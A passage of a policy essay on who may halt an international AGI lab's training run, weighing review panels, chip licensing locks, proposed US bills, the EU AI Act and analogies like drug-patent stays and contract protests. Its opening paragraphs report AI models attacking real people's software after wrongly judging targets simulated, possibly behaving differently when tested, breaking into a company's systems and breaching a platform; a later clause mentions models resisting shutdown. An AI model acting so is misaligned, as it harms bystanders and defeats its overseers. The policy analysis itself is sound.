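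Deeper investigations take much longer than days. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked the software of real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published three months later, found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Even then, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

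Sometimes nobody knows that there is anything to investigate. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a January 2026 test in which an early version of one of Anthropic's models broke into a real company's systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the break-in, and staff found it only in August. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious. A reviewer could work much faster from a specific allegation, which would show where to look, than from a member's vague worry, which would mean searching everything.

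Some of this could be done in advance. Resident reviewers who had followed the run from the start would already know its normal behavior and could spend the first hours on the new evidence. They still could not make the experts agree. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports interviews with 25 experts, who were divided on whether a model's misbehavior in a scenario built to tempt it means much. A member's alarm will often rest on that kind of evidence.

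### Evidence the others cannot see

A member that wants a halt may have evidence it cannot share. Its spies may have learned that a rival has planted a backdoor in the training data, or its weapons scientists may have found that the half-trained model can help design a pathogen. Explaining the evidence could expose the spies or reveal how to make the pathogen. Five of the nine founders in the Intelsat for AGI plan belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and have arrangements for sharing such secrets. The other four, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, are not members of the alliance, so they could find it harder to pass the same check.

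Commercial secrets cause similar trouble. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a review of internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could see it. The work took months, according to a METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

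METR kept the right to disclose which of its findings depended on redacted material, and could share its highest-level conclusions. A joint lab could copy this by letting a few reviewers with security clearances see all the evidence and tell the members only whether it justified a halt. Each government would have to trust reviewers whose reasoning it couldn't check, and a member halting on a pretext could also claim that its evidence was secret. But that member would at least have to invent evidence to show the reviewers, which is harder than hinting that some exists.

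### The collider and the AGI panel

Courts have been asked to stop a scientific project over a small chance of catastrophe. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy and others in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva until there had been a fuller safety review. The collider's operators sent the first beam around the ring on September 10. On September 26 the judge dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* for lack of jurisdiction, because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the collider and did not control it. She did not decide whether the machine could create a dangerous black hole.

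An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010, when the collider had been running at record energies for months. It held that speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner the right to sue. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had rejected a similar complaint that February, ruling that the complainant had to explain coherently how the feared disaster could happen, however large it might be.

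The German rule would suit a joint lab. It would stop a member from winning a halt just by mentioning extinction, and a member with a real concern could usually satisfy it. The American rulings are a worse model because both rested on who may sue whom, and would have been the same if the danger had been real. A treaty could avoid that by giving every member the right to a decision on the substance. The reviewer could then put Johnson's questions from "The Black Hole Case" to both sides, and could make some progress on them in a few days even without settling the science.

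OpenAI and Microsoft came closer to building such a screen. Under their earlier contract, OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had achieved AGI, and that declaration would have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology. In October 2025 they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, so a great deal of money depended on the verdict. The announcement did not name the experts or describe the test they would use.

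The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 the companies amended the contract so that the payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, whatever progress OpenAI's technology makes. This removed most of the panel's purpose before OpenAI had declared anything for it to verify. The companies had replaced an expert judgment with a date, which is a much less accurate measure of AGI but much harder to dispute. A joint lab cannot do the same, since nobody can know in advance when a run will become dangerous. MacAskill's draft treaty has the problem the companies had before the amendment, because it leaves an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI.

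### A screen in the hands of the majority

A screen could disable the kill switches in MacAskill's plan during an American takeover of the project, which is the situation they are meant for. If a halt needed a simple majority, the US, with 52% of the votes, could approve its own halts alone and block any halt the other members wanted. If a halt needed two-thirds, the other members could block an American halt but still could not pass their own.

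Replacing the vote with a technical panel solves only part of this problem. Members trying to stop a takeover would be making a claim about American intentions, which computer scientists are not especially qualified to judge. A government that was seizing the data centers would also be unlikely to wait for the panel's ruling or obey it.

The treaty could require screening for halts based on the model's danger but not for halts in response to a takeover. A member with a pretext might then claim to be responding to a takeover. The drafters could make that difficult by listing the events that count as one, such as locking out foreign staff, cutting off the other members' monitoring or moving the model to a site outside the project. Those events are much easier to confirm than the danger of a half-trained model. The list would not cover a quieter takeover, in which American managers let everyone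 keep their access but gradually stopped telling them anything important.

Defenders of screening can answer that the US may never accept unscreened halts, and that screened halts covering model safety are better than none. This is a fair point about negotiations, but the smaller members should know that screened halts would protect them against a dangerous model and give them very little protection against a dominant partner.

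### Who can physically stop the machines

A screen binds a member only if the member cannot stop the machines without going through it. If each founder has a working kill switch, the duty to ask a reviewer first is only a promise. Even without a switch, a host country can cut the electricity to data centers on its territory. With half of the computing capacity in the US, a screen would restrain the US, the largest host, less than members that rely on data centers abroad.

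Finke describes a scenario in which states collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. Finke attributes the idea to Aarne and Petrie (2025), whose work includes the mutual veto described earlier, and to Scher and Thiergart (2025). In the paper, Finke makes the more pessimistic assumption that states lack this power.

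Such a lock can be built with *offline licensing*, which Al Ramiah and colleagues list as a mechanism for a pause. Each chip needs a digitally signed license that permits a limited amount of computation. When the license runs out, the chip stops until it receives another. Operators can load the new license without connecting the chip to a network. If each license needs signatures from all nine members, any one of them can stop the lab by declining to sign.

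The length of the license determines how quickly a halt takes effect. With 30-day licenses, a member that discovers a danger at a random moment waits 15 days on average for the chips to stop. In the standing example, that delay adds $15 billion in expected losses. Daily licenses cut the average wait to half a day but make accidental halts more common. If each of nine members failed to sign on one day in a thousand, because of a lost message or a public holiday, the lab would stop by mistake about three times a year.

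Under this system the chips stop if any member withholds its signature, and a reviewer has no chance to step in. The designers could restore a check by requiring fewer signatures. If any six of the nine were enough to run the chips, no member could stop them alone, but four acting together could. The US would still need five partners to run the chips, so the lock would still guard against an American takeover. MacAskill proposes the same two-thirds rule for unlocking the encrypted model, if that proves technically feasible. That lock is meant to stop anyone from taking the finished model. It would not stop a run in progress, because the chips have to work on a usable copy.

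All of this depends on hardware that can resist tampering by its host country. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all of their mechanisms are ready to deploy, particularly those that require changes to the chips. A government that had seized a data center would physically hold the locks and have plenty of skilled engineers to try to break them.

### Letting a minority pass a halt

The best reply to the majority-control objection is to let a minority approve a halt. The treaty could give each member one vote on halts and let a halt pass with the support of, say, three of the nine. Alternatively, a halt could pass unless two-thirds of the weighted votes opposed it. Some weapons treaties reverse the burden in this way for inspections. To block a halt, the US would then need allies with nearly 15% of the votes, about as much as all the other founders hold combined.

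The same approach works for an independent panel, such as one with five reviewers who judge separately. If each reviewer recognizes a genuine halt 60% of the time and accepts a false one 20% of the time, 100 halts from the standing example would turn out as the table shows.

| Votes needed to pass a halt | Genuine halts blocked (of 10) | False halts passed (of 90) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
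| Three of five | 3.2 | 5.2 | $333 billion |
| Two of five | 0.9 | 23.6 | $158 billion |
| One of five | 0.1 | 60.5 | $192 billion |
| No screen | 0 | 90 | $270 billion |

Majority rule, the most familiar way to run a panel, does worse here than having no panel. It blocks nearly all the false halts, but also about a third of the genuine ones, and blocking a genuine halt costs far more than allowing a false one. If two votes out of five are enough to approve a halt, the panel saves $112 billion compared with having no panel, not counting the danger during the review.

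Minority approval has its own weakness among governments, because a member with a pretext needs only a few allies. Two might support its halt as a favor, or in return for support for a later halt of their own. Independent reviewers are harder to win over this way, but someone has to appoint them. If the lab appointed them by ordinary vote, the US would choose all five. The drafters could instead require six of the nine founders to approve each reviewer, for a single fixed term that begins before anyone knows which halts will come up.

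The reviewers also need different sources of evidence. If all five relied on the same test and always agreed, they would block four of the ten genuine halts under any of the three voting rules, and the total cost would rise to $454 billion.

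## Should training run or stop while the claim is reviewed?

The totals for the panel leave out the days reviewers spend deliberating. If training continues during a five-day review, every genuine halt they approve comes after five more days of danger, at $1 billion a day. If training stops at once, every false halt they reject has already idled the chips for five days, at $100 million a day. The reviewers, their evidence and their voting rule can be the same in both cases. Much of the dispute between supporters of ex ante screening and supporters of stop-first review is therefore about whether training should continue during the review.

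### Five days either way

Take a reviewer who never makes a mistake and needs d days. Let h be the expected loss from one more day of training on a dangerous run, which is the daily chance of disaster times its size, and let c be the cost of a stopped day. Training through the review costs g × h × d on average, and stopping costs (1 − g) × c × d. Stopping is better when

g × h × d > (1 − g) × c × d.

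In the running example, five more days of training have an expected cost of 10% of $5 billion, or $0.50 billion. Five idle days have an expected cost of 90% of $500 million, or $0.45 billion. Stopping costs $50 million less, but so small a difference between invented numbers is not a sound basis for a treaty.

The d cancels out, leaving g > c / (h + c), or 9.1%. So a slow review does not by itself favor either arrangement. Each extra day adds $100 million in expected losses if training continues and $90 million if it has stopped.

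This threshold is about three times the 2.9% at which the lab should honor a halt it cannot check, because that comparison was between 100 days of danger and 30 idle days, while each day of review trades one day of danger against one idle day. If g were 5%, the lab should honor the halt without a reviewer, but with a faultless one it should keep training until the verdict, because five days of training would cost $250 million on average and five idle days would cost $475 million.

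Real reviewers make mistakes, and this tips the balance a little toward stopping. The best panel in the earlier comparison needed two votes out of five to approve a halt, and its errors cost $158 billion over 100 halts. If training continues during the five-day reviews, the extra training before the panel approves about nine genuine halts adds $46 billion, for a total of $204 billion. If training stops, the idle days before the panel rejects about 66 false halts add $33 billion, for a total of $191 billion. Idle days before an approved halt add nothing if those days count toward its 30 days. A lenient panel approves many false halts anyway, so stopping during the review wastes less.

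The near tie also depends on the invented 0.1% daily chance of disaster. At 0.01% a day, five days of training costs $50 million on average and the run should continue, but at 1% it costs $5 billion and the run should stop. A reviewer who thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely should use their average, 0.37%. At that rate, five days of training costs about $1.9 billion, four times as much as five idle days. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore a reason to stop the run during the review, provided somebody has checked that the high estimate is credible.

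There are two reasons to let the run continue. First, stopping and restarting may cost money however short the review is. If that fixed cost is $50 million, training should continue only during reviews shorter than four and a half days. Second, stopping rewards a member that only wants delay. It gets a five-day delay even if its claim fails, and an average small founder in the Intelsat for AGI plan would pay only about $9 million of the delay's cost. It would not take many such halts to make continuing the better choice. The two options are equal at ten false halts for every genuine one, with stopping better below that ratio and continuing better above it.

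If training continues during the review, staff who know about it can commit a different abuse by rushing to finish the run before the verdict.

### When the dangerous step is known

Danger may not build up evenly during training. A half-trained model in a sealed data center could be nearly harmless until engineers connect it to outside networks or use it to design its successor. Suppose all the danger in a dangerous run comes from one such step, which has a 10% chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster. If there is a 10% chance that the halt is genuine, training through that step carries an expected loss of $10 billion from disaster, while training that stops short of it carries none.

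If nobody knows when in the remaining 100 days the step will come, a five-day review has a 5% chance of including it. The expected cost of training through the review is then $0.50 billion, the same as when danger builds up evenly. Knowing the date matters because the lab can then train up to the step and wait there if the reviewer hasn't finished.

The cost of waiting now depends heavily on how long the review takes. If the step is ten days away, a five-day review costs nothing. A 30-day review idles the chips for 20 days, at an average cost of $1.8 billion. That is still much cheaper than taking the step without a review. Waiting becomes the worse choice only if the chips sit idle for more than about 111 days.

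Before a run begins, when no member yet knows which halts it will want, the lab could list the steps that must wait if a claim is under review. First access to an outside network and first use in AI research are easy to define. The list would fail if the danger came from an ability that appeared without warning during ordinary training. A lab could let training continue up to a listed step if the claim concerns that step, and stop training at once if the claim concerns the model as it already is.

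### The order of June 2026

The US government stopped two AI models without any procedure for reviewing the decision. On June 12, 2026, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on national security grounds. The next day Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the order amounted in practice to a command to withdraw public access entirely. The models were already finished, so the order affected their use rather than their training, but it raised the same question of who decides what happens while a claim is reviewed.

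Anthropic had to take its case to the department that issued the order. Its senior technical staff met officials there on June 15, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs* (2026). By June 18, the company and the White House had reportedly begun drafting a joint framework for assessing such risks. Access to both models returned 19 days after the order, on July 1.

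Anthropic argued that the cybersecurity concern was less significant than officials claimed, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly called the concern vague and blamed a misunderstanding, though he said the government should have the authority to restrict dangerous technologies. The return to service after negotiations doesn't show who was right, because officials may have decided that the flaw was smaller than they had feared, the company may have fixed it, or the two sides may simply have made a deal.

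A joint lab would have the same problem if a member halted a run and lifted the halt after two weeks of private talks. The other members would not know whether the halt was genuine, so they could not use it to judge how much to trust the next one. They might also suspect that the member had been paid to lift it.

Bullock objected that the government had improvised the order from powers not designed for frontier AI and had given the company no due process. He took no position on whether the order was wise. His criticism is fair even if the danger was real, because a department can act within hours and still tell the company what evidence it has, who will hear an objection and when the order will end.

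Courts can also disagree about what should happen while a case is pending. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two lawsuits over being labeled a security risk earlier in the year. MeriTalk reports that a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction in one, but an appeals panel in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions in the other.

### Three American drafts

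Two bills introduced in July 2026 would give the government a procedure for stopping a company's training run, as would a third draft that Anthropic circulated in the fall. A government has less reason to hesitate than one partner stopping another, because it does not own the run and pays nothing for idle chips. It is also less likely to have a competing AI program that would gain from the delay.

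The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), also a House bill, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on October 16, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model.

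| Draft | During the review | When an answer is due | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Model is stopped or restricted | 30 days after the company requests a hearing | Order lapses within 45 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Model is stopped or restricted | 5 days after the company objects | Order stands |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Model keeps running | When the judge rules | Model keeps running |

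The FRONTIER Act is the bill that comes closest to a training halt, because section 8 covers a model's development as well as its release and internal use. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without waiting for a technical assessment. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing that the danger is too imminent for that. The order takes effect when the company receives it.

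The company then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. The secretary can issue one only while the provisional order is in force and, if the company requested a hearing, only after deciding the case. A secretary who hasn't issued a final order by the 45th day therefore loses the power to keep the model stopped. The secretary also can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A joint lab could use a similar rule against repeated halts.

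The bill's weak point is that the secretary who issues the order also decides whether it was justified, or appoints the officer who conducts the hearing. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. If a joint lab copied this arrangement, the member that ordered a halt would also judge whether it was justified. The lab could copy the bill's deadlines and burden of proof, but it would need a different judge. It would probably also want a faster review, because 45 idle days would cost $4.5 billion in the running example. The bill has one quicker route, in which the company applies to have the order lifted and the secretary must answer within 14 days.

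An order can also restrict only part of the work, or apply only while certain safeguards are missing. A joint lab could use the same idea to avoid choosing between full training and none. Suppose cutting a model off from outside networks removed 80% of the danger and slowed the run by 20%. The expected cost during a review would then be $38 million a day, compared with $100 million for full training and $90 million for a complete stop. These percentages are invented, and some dangers may have no partial remedy.

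The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies could ignore any other such order and challenge it in court. An agency could still try to act on a different ground, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals. The rules for a joint lab would have the same loophole, because a host government that lost a safety review could cut the lab's electricity and claim there was a problem with the grid.

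**The AI Kill Switch Act.** A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force during the review. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The company would therefore have a decision within about a week. If the system was safe, that wait would have cost $700 million in the standing example. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court, and the order has no expiry date.

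Delay thus helps the government under this bill and hurts it under the FRONTIER Act. A sensible rule would make delay count against whoever controls the review schedule. In the two American bills, the government controls it, so the government's order should lapse if it does nothing. In a joint lab whose majority appoints the reviewers, the members that want to resume training would control the schedule, so the halt should stand until there is a verdict.

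The AI Kill Switch Act would not help with a training run. The actions it lists, such as cutting off users, are for systems already in operation, and it applies only to companies that offer their systems to others. It also applies only after something has gone wrong outside structured testing, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing at least $100 million in damage. Waiting for an incident screens out most false alarms, but a member that feared the first incident would be the disaster would need to act sooner.

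According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

Neither bill compensates a company whose model turns out to be safe, and the penalties fall only on companies. Civil penalties for defying an order would reach $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act. If a one-day halt cost $100 million, a company could save money by paying the fine and continuing to train. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act adds prison terms of up to ten years for willful violations, but these would do little to deter a government.

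Under the leaked text of Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, DC, and no other agency could suspend a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In effect, a judge would screen claims in advance.

Critics thought this would protect dangerous models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the journalist Shakeel Hashim called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it makes a model much harder to block and lets the outside evaluators who check the labs certify themselves. Bullock argued that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said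 the draft had made him "viscerally angry". The complaint about evaluators also applies to the stop power, because evaluators would have to alert the government to an imminent danger within 72 hours. If they miss the danger, the Commerce Department may have no evidence to show a judge.

Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A spokesperson said the company had been advocating the proposals in the draft since June. The June order is the best argument for going to court first, because a judge might have narrowed or refused it before customers lost access. But Anthropic would benefit from a rule that kept its models running during a dispute, since it is one of the companies that the government would be stopping.

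The added danger of the court-first rule depends on how fast a judge can act. In other kinds of cases, federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, and it usually lasts up to 14 days. If Anthropic's bill allowed such orders, training would continue for perhaps a day before a judge could stop it. If the bill required a full hearing on the evidence first, training might continue for weeks. A joint lab could copy the faster process by keeping one judge on call to decide only whether the claim was serious enough to stop training for a week, not whether the run was dangerous.

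None of the three drafts is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On November 19, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a revised summary describing a version that would preserve stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no revised bill text had followed as of late November. The AI Kill Switch Act was before the Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire. Anthropic called the part of its draft that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it. That rewrite would not change the court-first rule.

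Amodei has since proposed something closer to a training halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called for legislation that would include a government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. If a member of a joint lab raised an alarm on the first day of a 60-day wait, reviewers would have two months to examine it without adding to the delay. But the lab would have to wait every time, even when nobody had raised an alarm.

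### One country acts and the others object

The closest legal parallel to a member's halt is in the European Union's AI Act. Articles 79 to 81 let one country act first against an AI system that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and let the others object afterward. The country's regulator evaluates the system and, if it breaks the rules, gives the company at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw it. If the company does neither, the regulator can restrict or ban the system on its national market. It must then notify the other member countries and the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

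The ban is in force while they consider it. They have three months to object, and if nobody does, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too. If any country objects, or the Commission thinks the ban is contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the company and the country that imposed the ban. It must decide within six months of the notification. If it finds the ban justified, all the countries must restrict the system, and if not, the country that imposed the ban must withdraw it. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the three-month limit drops to 30 days and the six-month limit to 60. Article 80 lets regulators follow a similar procedure when a company has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk.

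Several parts of this would suit a joint lab. A country doesn't need a majority to act, and a single objection is enough to start a review. The Commission conducts the review, so neither the country that acted nor those that objected judge their own case. A country whose ban turns out to be unjustified only has to withdraw it. Articles 79 to 81 set no penalty, so an honest regulator has little reason to fear being wrong.

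The parallel is limited because the Act does not generally apply to research and development before a system reaches the market, so no country could use this procedure to stop a training run. The regulator must also complete an evaluation and give the company time to respond before imposing a ban, so the procedure is slower to start than a kill switch.

The larger difference is who bears the cost. A national ban closes one country's market, but the company can still sell in the others, at least until they join in. Much of the cost of a ban based on a false claim therefore falls on customers in the country that imposed it, which makes a six-month wait tolerable. A halt in a joint lab stops the run for all nine members, and six months of idle chips would cost $18 billion in the standing example. A member could try to limit the loss by stopping only the chips on its own territory, but the rest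 would also sit idle until engineers rearranged the work.

A lack of objections would also be more informative in a joint lab. A country that sells few AI systems may not bother to object to a ban elsewhere, so three months without an objection shows only that nobody cared enough to complain. Members of a joint lab would have more reason to object, because a halt would cost them $100 million a day between them. If none of them objected within 24 hours, that would be decent evidence that they took the alarm seriously, and the treaty could let the halt continue without a full review. If any member objected, the halt would go to the reviewer, and training would stay stopped in the meantime.

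## How have other stop powers that take effect at once been used?

The three American drafts have no record of use yet. Some older stop powers that need nobody's prior approval have been in use for years, and their records show who used them, how often the stop proved unfounded and how lawmakers responded. The party that stops the work may profit from the delay, as a member with a rival AI program would, or it may be a government acting on safety or security grounds or an inspector who gains nothing either way. These are only analogies, and none involves anything like the $100 billion cost of blocking a genuine halt in the running example.

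### Generic drugs

A US patent holder can delay a competitor's drug for two and a half years by filing a lawsuit. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company that wants to sell a generic copy before the original's patents expire must tell the patent holder why it thinks those patents are invalid or don't cover its product. If the patent holder sues within 45 days, the Food and Drug Administration cannot approve the generic for 30 months unless a court rules against the patent sooner. No judge assesses the strength of the case before the delay begins.

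A brand-name company whose drug has sales of $1 billion a year takes in $2.5 billion over 30 months, and a patent suit costs a tiny fraction of that. Patients and insurers pay higher prices in the meantime. If the company loses its suit, it normally owes them nothing for the delay.

In 2002 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, published a study, *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration*. The FTC had already acted against several drug companies over agreements that took advantage of the Act, and it wanted to know whether their conduct was typical. It found that brand-name companies had sued the first generic applicant over 72% of the drugs in the study, and that the generic company had won 73% of the cases that courts had decided. In the cases the generic company won, the stay had protected a patent that was invalid or that the generic did not infringe.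 The 73% figure excludes pending and settled cases, and a company can lose a patent case it brought in good faith.

A joint lab could tolerate a failure rate of 73%, because the remaining 27% of halts would be genuine, far above the 2.9% threshold in the running example. The lab should therefore honor every halt it could not check. The same rate is much harder to defend for drug patents, because a patent holder that wrongly loses its stay can usually recover the lost sales as damages.

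Repeated stays were a clearer abuse. After a generic company had applied, the brand-name company could list another patent with the FDA, sue again and get another 30-month stay. The FTC (2002) identified eight instances, with extra delays of between four and 40 months. GlaxoSmithKline obtained five overlapping stays against generic versions of its antidepressant Paxil, lasting about 65 months in all. Courts had ruled on the later patents in four of the eight instances, and the brand-name company had lost every time.

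The FTC recommended allowing only one stay, and Congress largely agreed in December 2003. A generic application can now trigger only one 30-month stay, based on patents listed before the generic company applied. Congress kept the first stay. FTC chairman Muris told senators in *Testimony of The Honorable Timothy J. Muris* (2003) that new drugs are risky and costly to develop, which is the usual argument for protecting patents. The first stay also did less harm than its length suggests, because the FDA usually needed about as long to review a generic.

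The reform did not end the gaming. Companies also tried to delay generics by petitioning the FDA, and in November 2023 the FTC was still disputing more than 100 patent listings that it considered improper.

Unlike a drug company that stops a competitor, a member of a joint lab would bear some of the cost of a stop, because it partly owns the project. The members would also never tolerate a thirty-month stop. Leaving the chips idle for that long would cost about $91 billion in the running example, almost as much as blocking a genuine halt.

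### Government contracts

A company that loses a bid for a US government contract can stop the winner from starting work by filing a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and hears these disputes. If the company files in time, the contracting agency generally may not award the contract or let work on it proceed until GAO rules, which GAO must do within 100 days. The agency can override the suspension by finding in writing that the need is urgent or, after an award, that going ahead is in the country's best interests.

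An incumbent that has just lost its contract to a competitor has the most to gain from a protest. The agency still needs the work done, so it may extend the old contract or give the incumbent a temporary "bridge contract". Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a feeling in the market, "whether true or not", that incumbents protest for this reason.

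Companies rarely protest defense procurements. GAO (2025) told Congress that they had protested 2,301 of 143,503 over five years, or about 1.6%. The share was 7.4% for procurements worth more than $1 billion. Companies probably protest more when the stakes are larger, though agencies also have more chances to make a mistake in a large procurement.

In fiscal year 2025, GAO decided 380 protests on the merits and upheld 53, or 14%. That rate is typical, except for 2023, when it reached 31% because many companies won protests over the same health department contract. But 52% of all protests closed in 2025 got the company some relief, mostly because the agency changed course before GAO ruled. The failure rate is therefore 86% among protests decided on the merits but 48% among all those closed. It is unclear how many protests were unfounded, because agencies don't have to explain why they change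 course. They may have found a real mistake or just wanted to get the contract moving. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, which ended after private talks, is hard to interpret for the same reason.

GAO is fast by the standards of a court. From 2015 to 2024 it resolved about two-thirds of protests without full proceedings, in 23 days on average, and the rest in 78 days, for an overall average of about 42 days. According to GAO's annual report for fiscal year 2026, it met the 100-day limit in every case, but only after adjusting the deadlines for a government shutdown that closed its protest office for 43 days and interrupted 249 cases. If a joint lab's reviewers lost their funding for 43 days while a run was stopped, the idle chips would cost $4.3 billion, so the lab should fund its reviewers long in advance.

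Without an automatic stop, a ruling can come too late to change the outcome, as happened with a recent Air Force purchase of satellite terminals. A company called ATP Gov protested too late to trigger the suspension, so the winner kept working. GAO ruled for ATP in December 2024, finding that the Air Force had bought a terminal that did not meet its own requirements. The Air Force did not dispute the ruling but refused to reopen the competition because that would have cost too much and taken too long. GAO concluded that ATP had no effective relief. Similarly, if a joint lab kept training during a review, the ruling against its model could come after the model was finished.

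Protests of defense contracts fell by 48% over ten years, even though losing protesters faced no penalty. GAO can't say why but suggests several possible causes. In 2018 the Defense Department began giving losing bidders fuller explanations of its decisions, and GAO introduced a filing fee, which is now $500. Congress had also raised the minimum value at which companies could protest some defense orders. If the explanations helped, a joint lab might prevent some mistaken halts by showing every member the safety results as they come in.

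Congress has nevertheless pressed for stricter rules. In 2025, GAO responded by requiring credible allegations supported by evidence. Its earlier wording had seemed to accept allegations alone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, GAO applies the new standard to all protests, not only the defense cases Congress had asked about.

Making losers pay has been harder. In 2017 Congress created a trial program to charge large companies for failed defense protests, but repealed it before it collected any money. A narrower defense law from December 2025 lets the Defense Department withhold up to 5% of what it pays an incumbent for work during a protest. The incumbent forfeits the money only if GAO dismisses the protest for lacking any reasonable legal or factual basis (Harrison 2026, *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA*).

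The law firm Venable (2025) reads the 5% as an estimate of the extra profit that an incumbent makes during the protest. That may be too low, since GAO cites expected profit margins of 7% to 13% on government contracts, and an incumbent with a baseless protest could therefore forfeit 5% and still keep 2% to 8%. Bartolanzo and Dolman argue the opposite in *The 5 Percent Squeeze*, that the rule could deter legitimate protests, and nobody knows yet who is right. Another law firm, PilieroMazza, reports that the department missed its June 2026 deadline for writing the detailed rules, and that in July the agency in charge of civilian purchasing asked Congress for a similar power.

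GAO's job is easier than a joint lab reviewer's would be. GAO mostly compares what an agency did with what the agency had said it would do, and it can usually settle that from the documents, but no such documents exist for a half-trained model. The override would also be a bad idea in a joint lab, because it lets the party that wants to continue decide that its own work is too urgent to stop. In the Intelsat for AGI plan, that party could be the US.

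### Border controls inside the Schengen area

Countries in Europe's Schengen area have abolished passport checks at their shared borders, but any of them can restore the checks without the others' consent. Under the rules summarized by the European Commission, a country that faces an unforeseeable serious threat can start controls at once for a month and extend them to three months. If the threat is foreseeable, the country should normally give four weeks' notice, and can then impose controls for six months at a time, up to a total of two years, or three in exceptional cases.

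This is the closest of these powers to a unilateral halt, because governments that share a project each have the right to interrupt it on security grounds. The gain is mostly political, since a government can show voters that it is acting on migration or terrorism while commuters and neighbouring countries bear much of the inconvenience.

European governments seldom used their power to temporarily restore border checks before 2015. The European Commission's *Member States' notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control* (2026) is a numbered list that goes back to 2006. It had fewer than 40 entries when Germany restored checks on its Austrian border in September 2015, as large numbers of refugees arrived, and it reached number 500 in August 2026. Many of the entries are extensions of existing controls. Germany, Austria, France, Sweden, Norway and Denmark have kept some controls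 in place with little or no interruption for more than a decade, and ten countries had controls in place in mid-May 2026.

We can't give a failure rate, because nobody rules on each notification. Some of the stated reasons look weak. Slovenia and Italy both cited the Winter Olympics, held in Italy in February 2026, for border controls that ran until the second half of June. Both governments also listed terrorism, migration and wars abroad. Such a long list is hard to disprove, because at least one of the threats is always real.

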